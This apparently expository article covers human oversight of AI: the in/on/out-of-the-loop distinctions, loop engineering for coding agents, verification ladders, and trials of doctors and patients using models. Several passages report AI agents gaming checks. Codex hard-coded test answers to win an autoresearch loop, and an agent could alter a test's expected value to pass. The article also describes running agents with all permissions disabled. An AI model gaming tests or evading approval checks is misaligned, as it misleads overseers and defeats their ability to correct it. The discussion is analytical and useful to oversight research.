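# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI, and what happens when the human is removed

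## What it means for a person to be in, on or out of the loop

Human oversight of AI is the supervision of an AI system by people who have the authority to change what it does. It is most often called "human in the loop", a phrase engineers were using decades before anyone applied it to chatbots. The related phrases "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe looser arrangements. These terms have become more important with the spread of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps and use tools such as a command line or a browser. An agent can take hundreds of actions between one human instruction and the next, so how much a person can still change depends on where they are in that sequence.

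### One task, step by step

Suppose an online shop charges tax twice whenever a customer uses a discount code, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The developer's goal is for the shop to charge tax once. The developer turns that goal into a prompt, which is the instruction and context the model receives for its next step. The prompt might contain the bug report, the name of the file that computes prices and a request to leave the payment code alone. The agent drafts a plan (reproduce the fault, find the line, change it, run the tests) and takes an action, such as opening the file. The result of each action, such as a test that still fails, goes into the next prompt. *What is loop engineering?*, an IBM guide (Belcic and Stryker, 2026), describes the same cycle as acting, observing, deciding and repeating until the task is complete.

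Even in an ordinary coding session, software writes much of the "next prompt". When a test fails, the program around the model attaches the output and calls the model again. The developer returns only when the agent stops and needs a new instruction.

A person can stand at four points in this cycle:

- writing the prompts, both the opening one and the follow-ups;
- approving actions, for instance when the agent halts before deleting a file and shows a permission prompt, a request that a person approve that one action before it runs;
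- reviewing results, which here means reading the changed code;
- watching the run with the power to stop it.

A developer working alone often does all four at once. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this blurs the line between an agent's user and its overseer, since the person who wants the task finished is also supposed to notice when it is going wrong.

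In everyday speech, "human in the loop" can describe nearly all of these arrangements. An Axios article, *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), found that technology companies use the phrase in three ways: people give the system its instructions, the system hands over to a person at key moments, or people check the finished work. Its example of a handover was Operator, an OpenAI agent for online errands, which let the user take control to enter passwords and payment details. An executive who promises a human in the loop could mean any of the three, and they offer very different protection. Under the first meaning, a chatbot has a human in the loop whenever someone types a request, even if nobody reads the answer.

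### Gates and switches

A human is *in the loop* when the system must stop at some point and wait for a person to act. A human is *on the loop* when the system runs by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when no person approves the system's actions or can step in while it runs.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. Their test is whether the system would still produce its output without the person. If the coding agent needs the developer's approval before each command, it can't fix the bug while the developer is away. If it runs freely while the developer watches with a stop key, it fixes the bug even if the developer leaves.

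The test concerns cause and effect, not how well anyone does the job. A compulsory sign-off is a gate even when the person signs without reading. Baum and Laux conclude that only the switch role counts as oversight in the full sense, because an overseer is someone prepared and placed to monitor a process and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. A person who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but isn't overseeing anything. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of oversight in less critical tasks, adopts the same view. The terminology is a little awkward, since a developer who reads each command carefully before approving it is surely overseeing something. Baum and Laux would answer that this developer holds two roles at once. Either way, a required click is not evidence of supervision.

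One person can also have several roles in relation to the same machine. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for routing, and out of the loop for emergency braking. Whether there is a human in the loop therefore depends on which decision is meant.

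The reviewer's position depends on when the review happens. If the shop requires a developer's approval before new code goes live, the developer can block it. If the fix goes live at once and the developer reads the logs on Friday, the review can only change what the agent does next week. Baum and Laux still count this as a delayed form of being on the loop, and they add an "anticipatory" form in which a person sets limits before the system starts and revises them later. By the definitions above, a person who does only these things is out of the loop while the system runs. Those narrower definitions seem safer for actions that nobody can undo. If the agent deletes the customer database on Monday, a developer who reads the logs on Friday finds out too late to do much about it.

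### Where the phrase came from

The "loop" was originally a control loop, in which a sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, a motor or valve acts, and the sensor measures again. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) traces one of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" to a 1972 Goodyear Aerospace patent on automated aircraft control, which described a computer directing planes without the human controller. The phrase took on a negative meaning through experiments over the following years. Pilots whose manual control had been taken over by automation were slower to notice changes in how the aircraft responded, and recovered less well, than pilots who had kept flying by hand.

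In this tradition, being in the loop depends partly on attention. Merat and colleagues, a working group of researchers and carmakers, define a driver as in the loop when physically controlling the vehicle and monitoring the situation, and on the loop when only monitoring. A driver who has stopped monitoring is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. Merat and colleagues treat these states as points on a continuum of engagement, whereas Baum and Laux see a sharp division.

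The same issue also arose in the remote control of machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms at different degrees of automation. Engineers were then moving towards supervisory control, in which a computer handles short stretches of work by itself while a distant person monitors it and occasionally takes over or reprograms it. The report's lasting contribution was a ten-step scale of automation. In the wording that became standard in 2000, the scale runs roughly as follows.

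| Level | What the computer does | Where the person stands for that action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | In the loop |
| 2–4 | Offers options, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Out of the loop |
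| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the person only on request, or only if it decides to | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Out of the loop |

The right-hand column is not part of the original scale. Baum and Laux argue that the step from level 5 to level 6 is the most important, and that the scale hides this by presenting it as one more increment. If the operator is distracted, no action goes ahead at level 5, but every action does at level 6. The column also applies to one action at a time. An agent that reports each command just after running it is at level 7 for that command, but a developer who reads the reports as they arrive can still halt the task, and so is on the loop for the task as a whole.

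In interviews reported in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), almost all the practitioners described human in the loop as the current default, and many expected to move to human on the loop. One, from the energy industry, described building confidence in a system and then seeing how to "incrementally release the human". A participant working on defence surveillance saw no way to make that move, because national law requires a human to be responsible for lethal decisions.

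The best-known definitions of the three phrases come from work on weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, divides robotic weapons into three groups. In-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command, on-the-loop weapons do so under an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons can do so without human input. These definitions concern the authority to kill, whereas the aviation researchers were concerned with attention. The report also classes a weapon with a nominal supervisor as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. It quotes Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer and an advocate of such weapons, who agreed that oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

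Governments did not adopt the same vocabulary. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted in a review of US policy that the American directive on these weapons calls on-the-loop systems "human-supervised autonomous weapon systems" and classifies them as a type of autonomous weapon. A campaigner and a Pentagon official could both describe the same missile battery accurately, yet give opposite impressions of how much control a human had.

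In machine learning, the phrase has yet another meaning. In O'Reilly's *Introduction to human-in-the-loop machine learning*, the human mostly labels data used to train and test a model. *Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) sorts the methods by who controls the learning process. In active learning, the system keeps control and selects the examples it is least certain about for a person to label. The labels make the model more accurate, but the person may never see any of the decisions it makes once it is in use.

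To a pilot, a person "in the loop" is someone alert enough to take over; to an arms-control lawyer, it is someone who gives the order; and to a machine-learning engineer, it is someone who labels images. Mitchell and colleagues argue that all three meanings now apply to the user of an AI agent, who must prevent unintended harm and authorise consequential actions, and whose responses may also become training data.

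Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the confusion between two meanings of "in the loop" has become useful to people selling AI systems. When a colleague keeps you in the loop, you receive information and usually need do nothing. In a control loop, someone or something has to act. Wilson and colleagues argue that companies can use the phrase to reassure people that a human has to act, when that human only receives information or helped to train the model years ago. They would rather drop the metaphor for decision systems altogether, because a decision about a loan or a job does not flow back to its inputs as a robot's movements do. That may be unrealistic, because the phrase is so well established. The gate-and-switch test gives the words a definite meaning without requiring a literal loop. It also catches the abuse that concerns Wilson and colleagues, because however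 a system is marketed, a person is out of the loop if their absence would change nothing and they could not have stopped anything.

### Who writes the prompts and who checks the results

"Removing the human from the loop" can mean that a system takes over writing the prompts or that it takes over checking the results. Either, both or neither of these changes can happen, which gives four cases.

| | A person checks the result | A system checks the result |
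|---|---|---|
| **A person writes the prompts** | Someone asks a chatbot for a letter of complaint and reads it before posting it | A shopkeeper asks a model to translate a product page, and a program scans the text for banned words and publishes it |
| **A system writes the prompts** | Each morning a mail program has a model draft replies, and the owner reads every draft before sending it | Each night a program sends new product pages to the model for translation, and another program scans and publishes them |

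In the tax bug example, either change can happen without the other. The developer could set up a program that collects new bug reports every night and prompts the agent to fix each one. *Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) describes this as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent", and quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, saying that loops now do the prompting Cherny used to do. A reusable design for such a loop is called a loop specification. The developer no longer writes prompts but can still read every fix in the morning before any of them goes live. Alternatively, the developer could keep typing each prompt by hand but let fixes go live whenever they pass the test suite, without anyone checking the code.

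Baum and Laux describe an early-warning system in intensive care that monitors patients and raises alerts without a user's prompt, while a clinician decides whether to act on them. The clinician is on the loop for the alerts, which appear without the clinician's input, and in the loop for any treatment that needs a clinician's order to begin.

The table uses "checking" for both approving an action beforehand and reviewing a result afterwards, which catch different mistakes. A check by a system also usually depends on a person, such as whoever wrote the shop's tests. If the agent wrote those tests too, the checks in the right-hand column provide less assurance than they appear to.

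The left-hand column can also mislead because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should override it. Suppose the developer reads the tax fix and notices that the rounding looks odd, but approves it because every test has passed. The fix then counts as checked by a person, although the developer relied on the tests instead of their own judgement. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

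Automation bias differs from approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests for approval pile up. Automation bias can spoil even the first decision of the day, and it does not require laziness. Baum and Laux suggest that the intensive-care clinician, after long exposure to the alerts, may come to see danger in the terms the system uses. Such a clinician can still disagree with an alert, but does so using an understanding of the patient that the system helped to form. This makes the check less independent, and independence was much of the reason for having a clinician there.

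### Safety and human agency

People who want a human in the loop usually want safety and human agency. Safety means fewer and less severe harms. Human agency means people's capacity to set goals, understand what a system does for them and change the outcome. The two often occur together. For example, a developer who understands the tax fix is more likely to notice if it is wrong.

Automatic emergency braking can make a driver safer by preventing a collision, but it leaves the driver no agency over the car in that moment, because the car brakes before the driver could react. Baum and Laux note that drivers can regain some agency in advance if they are allowed to adjust how sensitive the braking is, perhaps within legal limits. A driver who uses that agency to set the sensitivity very low is probably less safe.

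The conflict between speed and human control is harder to settle when lives are at stake. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the case of a plane on its way to bomb South Korea, with no time to put a human in the loop. Waiting for a person to decide keeps the use of force under human control, but people on the ground may die as a result. Altman asked how high the system's confidence would have to be before it fired, but did not give a figure.

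## How systems take over the writing of prompts

Programmers were building systems to prompt their agents before anyone called it loop engineering. *Loop Engineering: Building Blocks, Adoption, and Impact* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) traces one version to July 2025, when the developer Geoffrey Huntley published a short script that repeatedly fed a coding agent the same prompt. The agent started afresh each time and kept its progress in files.

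The practice got its name in June 2026, after people at the AI companies quickly changed how they described their own work. In February, Boris Cherny of Anthropic explained why the company still hired developers: "Someone has to prompt the Claudes" (Willison, 2026). By the start of June he was saying "I don't prompt Claude anymore", in an interview that WorkOS summarised in *Key takeaways from Boris Cherny on building Claude Code* (2026). On 7 June Peter Steinberger, who wrote the agent OpenClaw, told developers to stop prompting coding agents: "You should be designing loops that prompt your agents." His post had more than eight million views by mid-July. Osmani named the practice the same day, in a post that was less enthusiastic than the slogans and warned readers about the cost.

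Cherny went further at a conference the next day, saying that "another Claude" now does the prompting and that Claude also looks through GitHub and X to work out what to build next (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code*). Claude would then help choose the goals as well as write the prompts. In the interview that WorkOS summarised, Cherny had said that most of these product ideas were still bad, though he expected most to be good within months. Cherny's company sells the tokens that loops use, and Lulla and colleagues found developers who suspect that this explains some of the enthusiasm.

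The main argument for loops is that they remove the time agents spend waiting for a developer's next prompt. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, made this argument in a March 2026 No Priors interview, *Andrej Karpathy on code agents, autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*. An agent can work alone for perhaps twenty minutes on a well-specified task, so a developer can run several at once and move between them. But each agent that finishes sits idle until the developer prompts it again, and beyond some number, adding agents only means that more of them are waiting. "You can't be there to prompt the next thing", Karpathy said, and his remedy was to arrange everything once and press go.

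This assumes that the person's prompts add little beyond delay, and that something other than the person can tell good results from bad. Karpathy accepts the second condition. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that the advice applies where objective metrics exist, and quotes him on other tasks: "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse". Without a metric, someone still has to read the output, so the work waits for the person reviewing results instead of the person writing prompts.

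### The parts of a loop

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, distinguishes the agent's inner cycle of acting and observing from the outer loops that start the agent, verify its work and run it again. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, supplies the inner cycle. The developer designs the outer loop, and Macedo (2026) divides the specification for that loop into parts in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*.

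One of Macedo's examples is a loop that raises test coverage (the share of a program's code that its tests run) to 100% in one folder.

- The trigger starts the loop. Here a developer types a command, but a schedule or an event such as a new bug report could do the same.
- The goal is full coverage of the folder, which a program can measure.
- During execution, the agent records the current coverage, picks the least-covered file and writes one test for it.
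- Verification requires the new test to fail when the bug is present and pass when it is absent. The agent keeps the test only if nothing else broke.
- The stopping rule ends the run at full coverage, after two rounds without progress, or at a fixed number of rounds. Each ending has its own name, so that running out of rounds never counts as success.
- Memory is a record of progress and decisions on disk, because the model forgets everything between runs.

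Macedo would build a loop only when the result of one round changes what the agent does in the next. A program that asks a model to summarise each morning's messages is a scheduled prompt, since yesterday's summary has no effect on today's. Macedo also rules out goals that are purely a matter of taste, such as "write a Nobel-worthy novel", because no repeatable check could end the run.

### Five levels of verification

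Macedo and Osmani both think the check is harder to design than the instructions. Macedo sorts checks into a five-level ladder.

| Level | What decides that the work is done | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A deterministic test | A program finishes without an error, or its output matches a stored correct answer |
| 2 | A rule about the text | The file follows a required format |
| 3 | A result from the field, which takes time | The new version works when deployed, or a customer responds well |
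| 4 | A model acting as judge | A second model scores the work against written criteria |
| 5 | A human checkpoint | A person approves the result |

Levels 1 and 2 can run unattended. Level 3 is objective but slow. At levels 4 and 5, a model's or a person's judgement replaces a test, and Macedo classes the human checkpoint as supervision rather than verification. The person comes last because the levels rank checks by how repeatable they are and how well they work without anyone present, and a person does badly on both. The levels don't rank checks by how likely they are to reveal that the developer asked for the wrong thing.

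Macedo's main advice is "do not pretend that level 4 is level 1", but the difference can be hard to see in practice. Claude Code has a command, /goal, that keeps an agent working until it meets a stated condition. Each time the agent tries to stop, a second model checks the condition and may send it back to work. Osmani (2026), in *Practical Loop Engineering*, points out that this second model only reads the session's transcript to see whether the agent met the stated rules, and does not judge the quality of the work. If the condition is a page-speed score, a deterministic tool produces the score, but the loop ends when the second model decides from the transcript that the condition is met.

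### A morning triage loop, step by step

Osmani's original post describes a loop that runs each morning on a software project. The table shows the work from start to finish and where a person is still involved.

| Step | Who or what does it | Does a person still do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Start the session | A schedule | No |
| Read yesterday's failed tests, the open bug reports and recent changes | A triage agent | No |
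| Decide which findings deserve work | The agent | No |
| Prompt an agent to make each fix | The agent running the loop | No |
| Draft the fix in a separate copy of the code | A second agent | No |
| Review the draft against the tests and the project's written rules | A third agent | No |
| Propose the change to the project and update the ticket | Software connected to the project's tools | No |
| Record what the agents tried and what remains open | The loop, in a file it reads the next day | No |
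| Deal with anything the loop could not handle | The developer, from an inbox | Yes |
| Confirm that the code works before releasing it | The developer | Yes |
| Design the loop and write the project's rules | The developer, mostly in advance | Yes |

In the third row, an agent chooses which problems deserve attention before the developer has seen any of them. That choice used to be part of the developer's job. A bug that the agent treats as unimportant may stay in the findings file, and the developer will see it only if they open the file.

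Confirming that the code works also depends heavily on the developer's habits. The loop produces a pull request, a proposed change to the project that someone normally has to accept, but that person can accept it without reading it closely. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, Osmani admits he nearly did this after asking an agent to study competing products and draft changes that would close the gaps. He read the agent's research but not its code, and almost published changes that would have made the product more complicated for little benefit.

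Another of Osmani's loops shows where the arrangement works well. One of his open-source projects was receiving up to 80 or 90 pull requests a day. The project does not accept translations, because its maintainers can't read all the languages. A person made that judgement once and wrote it as a rule clear enough for a program to apply, so a scheduled agent can close those requests automatically.

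### Four hand-offs

Osmani also relays the Claude Code team's four-part classification of loops, which is ordered by how much the developer gives up. De Oliveira and Segner set it out in *Getting started with loops*.

In a turn-based loop, the developer still writes every prompt but hands off part of the checking. The developer might give the agent a file of instructions to open the web page it has changed, click the new button and look for errors before reporting back. In a goal-based loop, the developer also hands off the decision about when to stop, for instance by asking for a page-speed score of 90 and allowing five tries. In a time-based loop, the developer hands off the trigger to a schedule. The agent might look at a pull request every five minutes, answer any review comments and repair failing tests.

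In a proactive loop, the developer hands prompting over to the system. In de Oliveira and Segner's example, a routine searches a feedback channel for bug reports every hour, has agents explore three solutions to each bug, and has a judge model criticise the results. The developer set this up and can turn it off, but takes no part while it runs.

A developer who follows this sequence starts to automate checking long before giving up prompting, which comes last. In principle, either can be automated without the other, but this example also runs the agents in a mode where they never pause for permission, and it uses a model as the reviewer. A developer who copies it as written therefore automates the prompts, the approvals and the first review together.

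### Autoresearch and the value of a score

Karpathy's own demonstration, autoresearch, uses an AI agent to improve the training of a much smaller language model. Karpathy (2026) explains in *autoresearch*, the project's documentation, that only three files matter. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and it stays fixed. The second holds the training code, and the agent may change anything in it. The third, a page of plain-language instructions, is the only file the human edits. The agent alters the training code, trains the small model for five minutes, reads the score, and keeps the change only if the score improved. It runs about twelve experiments an hour. Karpathy tells users to "disable all permissions" first, so nobody approves the agent's individual actions either.

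*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments over two days and found about 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied those changes to a larger model, it trained 11% faster. Fewer than 3% of the experiments helped, so a person deciding on each one would have worked through about 680 that didn't. Karpathy told the No Priors podcast that he had already tuned the code by hand, with two decades of experience, and that an overnight run still found settings he had missed. Some of these settings interacted, so changing one required changing the others.

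All this depended on the score, which measures how many bits the model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text that it did not train on. A lower score means better predictions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the method's success to this "scalar and unambiguous" signal, a single number that showed whether each change had helped. The fixed five minutes made the experiments comparable and limited the time lost when one failed. A letter of complaint has no such score, and finding out whether it worked might take weeks.

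Karpathy argued that agents could improve any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, used a variant of the method on Liquid, the company's template software, and found dozens of small changes that together made it 53% faster at its main work, according to Willison. Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for better model designs and settings. He replied that those methods were far weaker than his agent, which could write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments.

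*Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) reports that classical search methods consistently beat language-model agents when the list of things to adjust is fixed in advance, but that the gap narrows substantially when the agent is allowed to rewrite the training code. The agent's advantage, then, is that it can try things nobody put on the list, which also makes its behaviour harder to predict.

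### When the test and the goal differ

The practitioner André Lindenberg warned, in an article that Lulla and colleagues quote, that a loop "satisfies the gate you wrote", which may not capture the goal behind it. In the online shop that charges tax twice, an agent could make a failing test pass by changing the total that the test expects. The loop would then report success while customers kept paying the tax twice.

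Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, saw something close to this on a real product. Their software has to work out, from an error-ridden transcript of someone reciting the Quran from memory, which verses the person recited and where each one begins and ends. They gave the job to two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in an unattended loop modelled on autoresearch. Each agent had three runs, with a limit of 30 experiments or one hour. The score measured errors, and a program that did nothing scored 2.

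Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude 0.078. But each Codex program had between 19 and 41 verse numbers typed directly into the code, while Claude's programs had none. Codex had largely memorised the answers to individual test recordings. The scoring program rewarded this memorisation even though it was a level 1 check, the most rigorous on Macedo's ladder, and gave the same result every time.

In a second round, Askarbekuly and colleagues withheld some recordings from the agents, told both agents they had done so, removed the correct answers from the error reports and isolated the runs from one another. The memorised answers disappeared. Codex, which had gamed the first test, turned out to have the better general method. Its error in identifying and dividing verses on the unseen recordings was 0.085, against 0.121 for Claude, although it failed to reject one recording that was not a recitation.

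The study had only three runs per agent in each round and changed four things at once, so it can't show which change stopped the memorising. It suggests that a better check can fix a failing loop without putting a person back into every round, though people still had to look at the code to discover that the first check was faulty. The project's best program scored about ten times better on unseen recordings than the hand-built software, and it now runs in the product.

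### How far the practice has spread

Macedo read all fifty designs in the Loop Library, a public catalogue, and recorded the main form of verification in each. Half relied on a deterministic test and another fifth on a rule, so 70% were at levels 1 and 2. A model was the main judge in 22%. Only one loop relied mainly on a human checkpoint.

That last figure understates how much people are involved. Human approval appeared in 36% of the designs, mostly before actions that were destructive, financial or visible to outsiders, and a person started 78% of the loops by hand. Macedo concludes that practitioners have made more progress on determining when the work is done than on running without a person. The sample is one catalogue read by one researcher, and it doesn't show whether anyone uses the published designs.

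In August 2026, Lulla and colleagues searched a sample of 36,710 actively maintained open-source projects for autonomous loops in use. They confirmed loops in 217 of them, or 0.59% of the projects left after they removed duplicates and dead links. Repository events triggered 180 of the 217, and most of those loops reviewed pull requests automatically. The typical public loop therefore reviews proposed changes, whereas Cherny describes fleets of agents building software overnight.

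The true number is surely higher, because loops that run on a developer's own computer and systems inside companies leave no trace in public projects. But counting configuration files can also overstate use. One project had logged 6,290 runs of an automated triage job, but the agent had not started in any of the runs the researchers checked.

Many programmers think the idea is just "a renamed cron job", after the decades-old tool that runs a command on a timetable. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz asked practitioners for examples and received about 210 replies. He judged that most of the concrete cases were timetables or event triggers that started an agent, which is more capable than an ordinary program. One commenter replied that the agent makes the difference, because an ordinary scheduled program does the same thing every time and an agent may not, so the agent needs guardrails. Under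 Macedo's rule, a design is a loop if one run's result changes the next run. An automatic reviewer that treats each pull request separately would probably fail that test, and so might many of the examples Orosz received.

Lulla and colleagues reviewed eleven practitioner sources and found no systematic evidence for the claimed benefits of loops. The impressive numbers are self-reported, such as the roughly 1,300 agent-written pull requests a week that an engineer at the payments company Stripe described on a podcast. The sources largely agree on what a good loop contains, but several built on Osmani's posts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Lulla and colleagues have designed a controlled experiment that compares agents with and without an explicit goal, with and without automatic feedback on code quality, and with two ways of answering the agent's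 questions. They have not yet reported results.

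## What human prompting adds and what it costs in accuracy

A person's prompt can supply a goal, facts the system lacks, preferences, and permission to act. For the online shop that charged tax twice, the developer's prompt included a goal (charge tax once), some facts (the bug report and the name of the file that computes prices), and a limit on what the agent could change (leave the payment code alone). It could also have included a preference, such as making the smallest possible change. When a loop takes over the prompting, how much the work suffers depends on which of these the system can get elsewhere.

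### What a system can supply for itself

Agents can already choose limited goals. The triage agent in Osmani's morning loop decides which bugs are worth fixing, but its choices serve a broader goal that the developer chose, a working product. An agent could choose the broader goal too, but then it would be hard to say whose purpose the work served or what would count as a mistake by the agent.

Facts missing from a prompt are easier to recover if they are written down somewhere. If a developer doesn't name the file that computes prices, a coding agent can find it with a short search of the project. But the agent has to ask about anything nobody wrote down, such as a phone call in which the accountant agreed to tax one product differently.

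A system can also ask about preferences, or infer them from past choices, but people don't always have settled preferences, and a question at the start of a task can't elicit one they form later. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use a web-browsing agent, and saw their idea of a correct result change as the work went on. Some participants revised the plan after the agent had given its final answer. One noticed an error and decided it was acceptable.

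Permission differs from information because an agent can't obtain it by correctly predicting that the developer would allow a change to the payment code. The developer can give permission in advance through a rule, but a system that authorises itself has dropped the requirement for permission.

### What patients leave out

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), provides the best evidence that people can be the less reliable part of a human-AI pair. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill at home and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a good answer might name. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command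 R+) or their usual source at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. They collected 600 responses from each group.

When given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

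In conversations with users, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their score with the full text. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the user's first message left out needed information in 16 of them. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

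But at least as much accuracy was lost after the model had answered. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that users wrote down, 38.7% were correct. Users were hardly better at picking the right suggestion than if they had chosen at random, and a better prompt might not have fixed that.

The 94.9% also reflects a lot of human help, because the models tested "alone" relied on doctors to choose the symptoms in the scenario and describe them clearly. The figure is best understood as the score with a complete prompt, and the trial compares complete prompts with the ones that ordinary people write. An answer also counted as correct if any condition it listed matched, which favours longer lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

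The models were from 2024, and newer ones know more medicine. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether that would help real users or widen the gap. Developers can't easily find out by simulation either. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its success on a scenario didn't predict how well people did on it.

Missing facts seem to matter more than clumsy phrasing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tested one model on three sets of medical questions. The model scored between 58% and 69% with limited patient information and between 86% and 91% with all of it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 radiology study, found that a prompt asking the model to reason step by step added 5 percentage points over a default prompt. The models and tasks differ,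 so the comparison is rough.

### When the model asks the questions

If patients don't know which symptoms matter, a model can interview them, as a doctor would. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four asked follow-up questions before settling on a diagnosis, and they were on average 27.6% more accurate. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the chatbot's top five suggestions included the diagnosis that the participant reported receiving from a health professional, so they probably counted some wrong answers as correct.

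A checklist of questions was apparently enough to recover much of what people leave out. In two versions, the questions covered the standard topics doctors learn to ask about, such as when the symptom began and what makes it worse, and the combined accuracy was 77.5%. Two others let the model decide what to ask and reached 72.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Models don't necessarily behave this way unless someone tells them to. In a small comparison in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything in 9 of 12 conversations. A standing instruction reduced that to zero. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), however, describes a 2024 benchmark, MediQ, on which models diagnosed less accurately when researchers prompted them to ask follow-up questions. The models of 2024 may not have been good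 enough at choosing useful questions or using the answers.

Clarifying questions also change how people treat the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make everyday decisions with an assistant, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation within a week. For half the participants, the assistant first asked about two preferences, for example whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Each participant received three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement, perhaps by proposing installation in two weeks.

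People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and spent less time reviewing its answer, 55 seconds on average against 81. They accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. Some of that increase was reasonable, because the answers they received followed the preferences they had just stated, while the other group got one option or the other at random. More worryingly, the group that answered questions accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault lay in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it lay elsewhere. Someone who has just discussed installation seems more willing to accept the installation plan, even though the discussion didn't involve checking the date.

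### Doctors with a model, and the model without them

Medical training doesn't remove the problem. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 US doctors to work through written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which is no clear difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Each doctor wrote their own prompts, whereas the researchers had refined the prompt for the model-alone runs over several attempts. Goh and colleagues therefore suggested that training doctors to prompt might help. Prompting is a plausible explanation, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial never tested it. Doctors might equally have stuck with their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions.

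Later trials help separate these explanations because participants no longer had to compose the main prompt. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of cases and the same scoring, but had doctors paste each case into a version of GPT-4 with ready-made instructions. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) gave students a standard prompt and made sure they entered the whole case. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) showed participants a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, so they didn't have to prompt the model at all.

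| Trial | Who wrote the prompt | People without the model | People with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors | Each doctor | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, 70 doctors | The researchers | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Roemer and colleagues, 68 students | The researchers | 32.4% | 77.5% | 71.6% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, 97 doctors and trainees | Nobody in the trial group | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

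The top two rows show points for diagnostic reasoning and the bottom two show correct diagnoses, so scores can be compared within a row but not always between rows.

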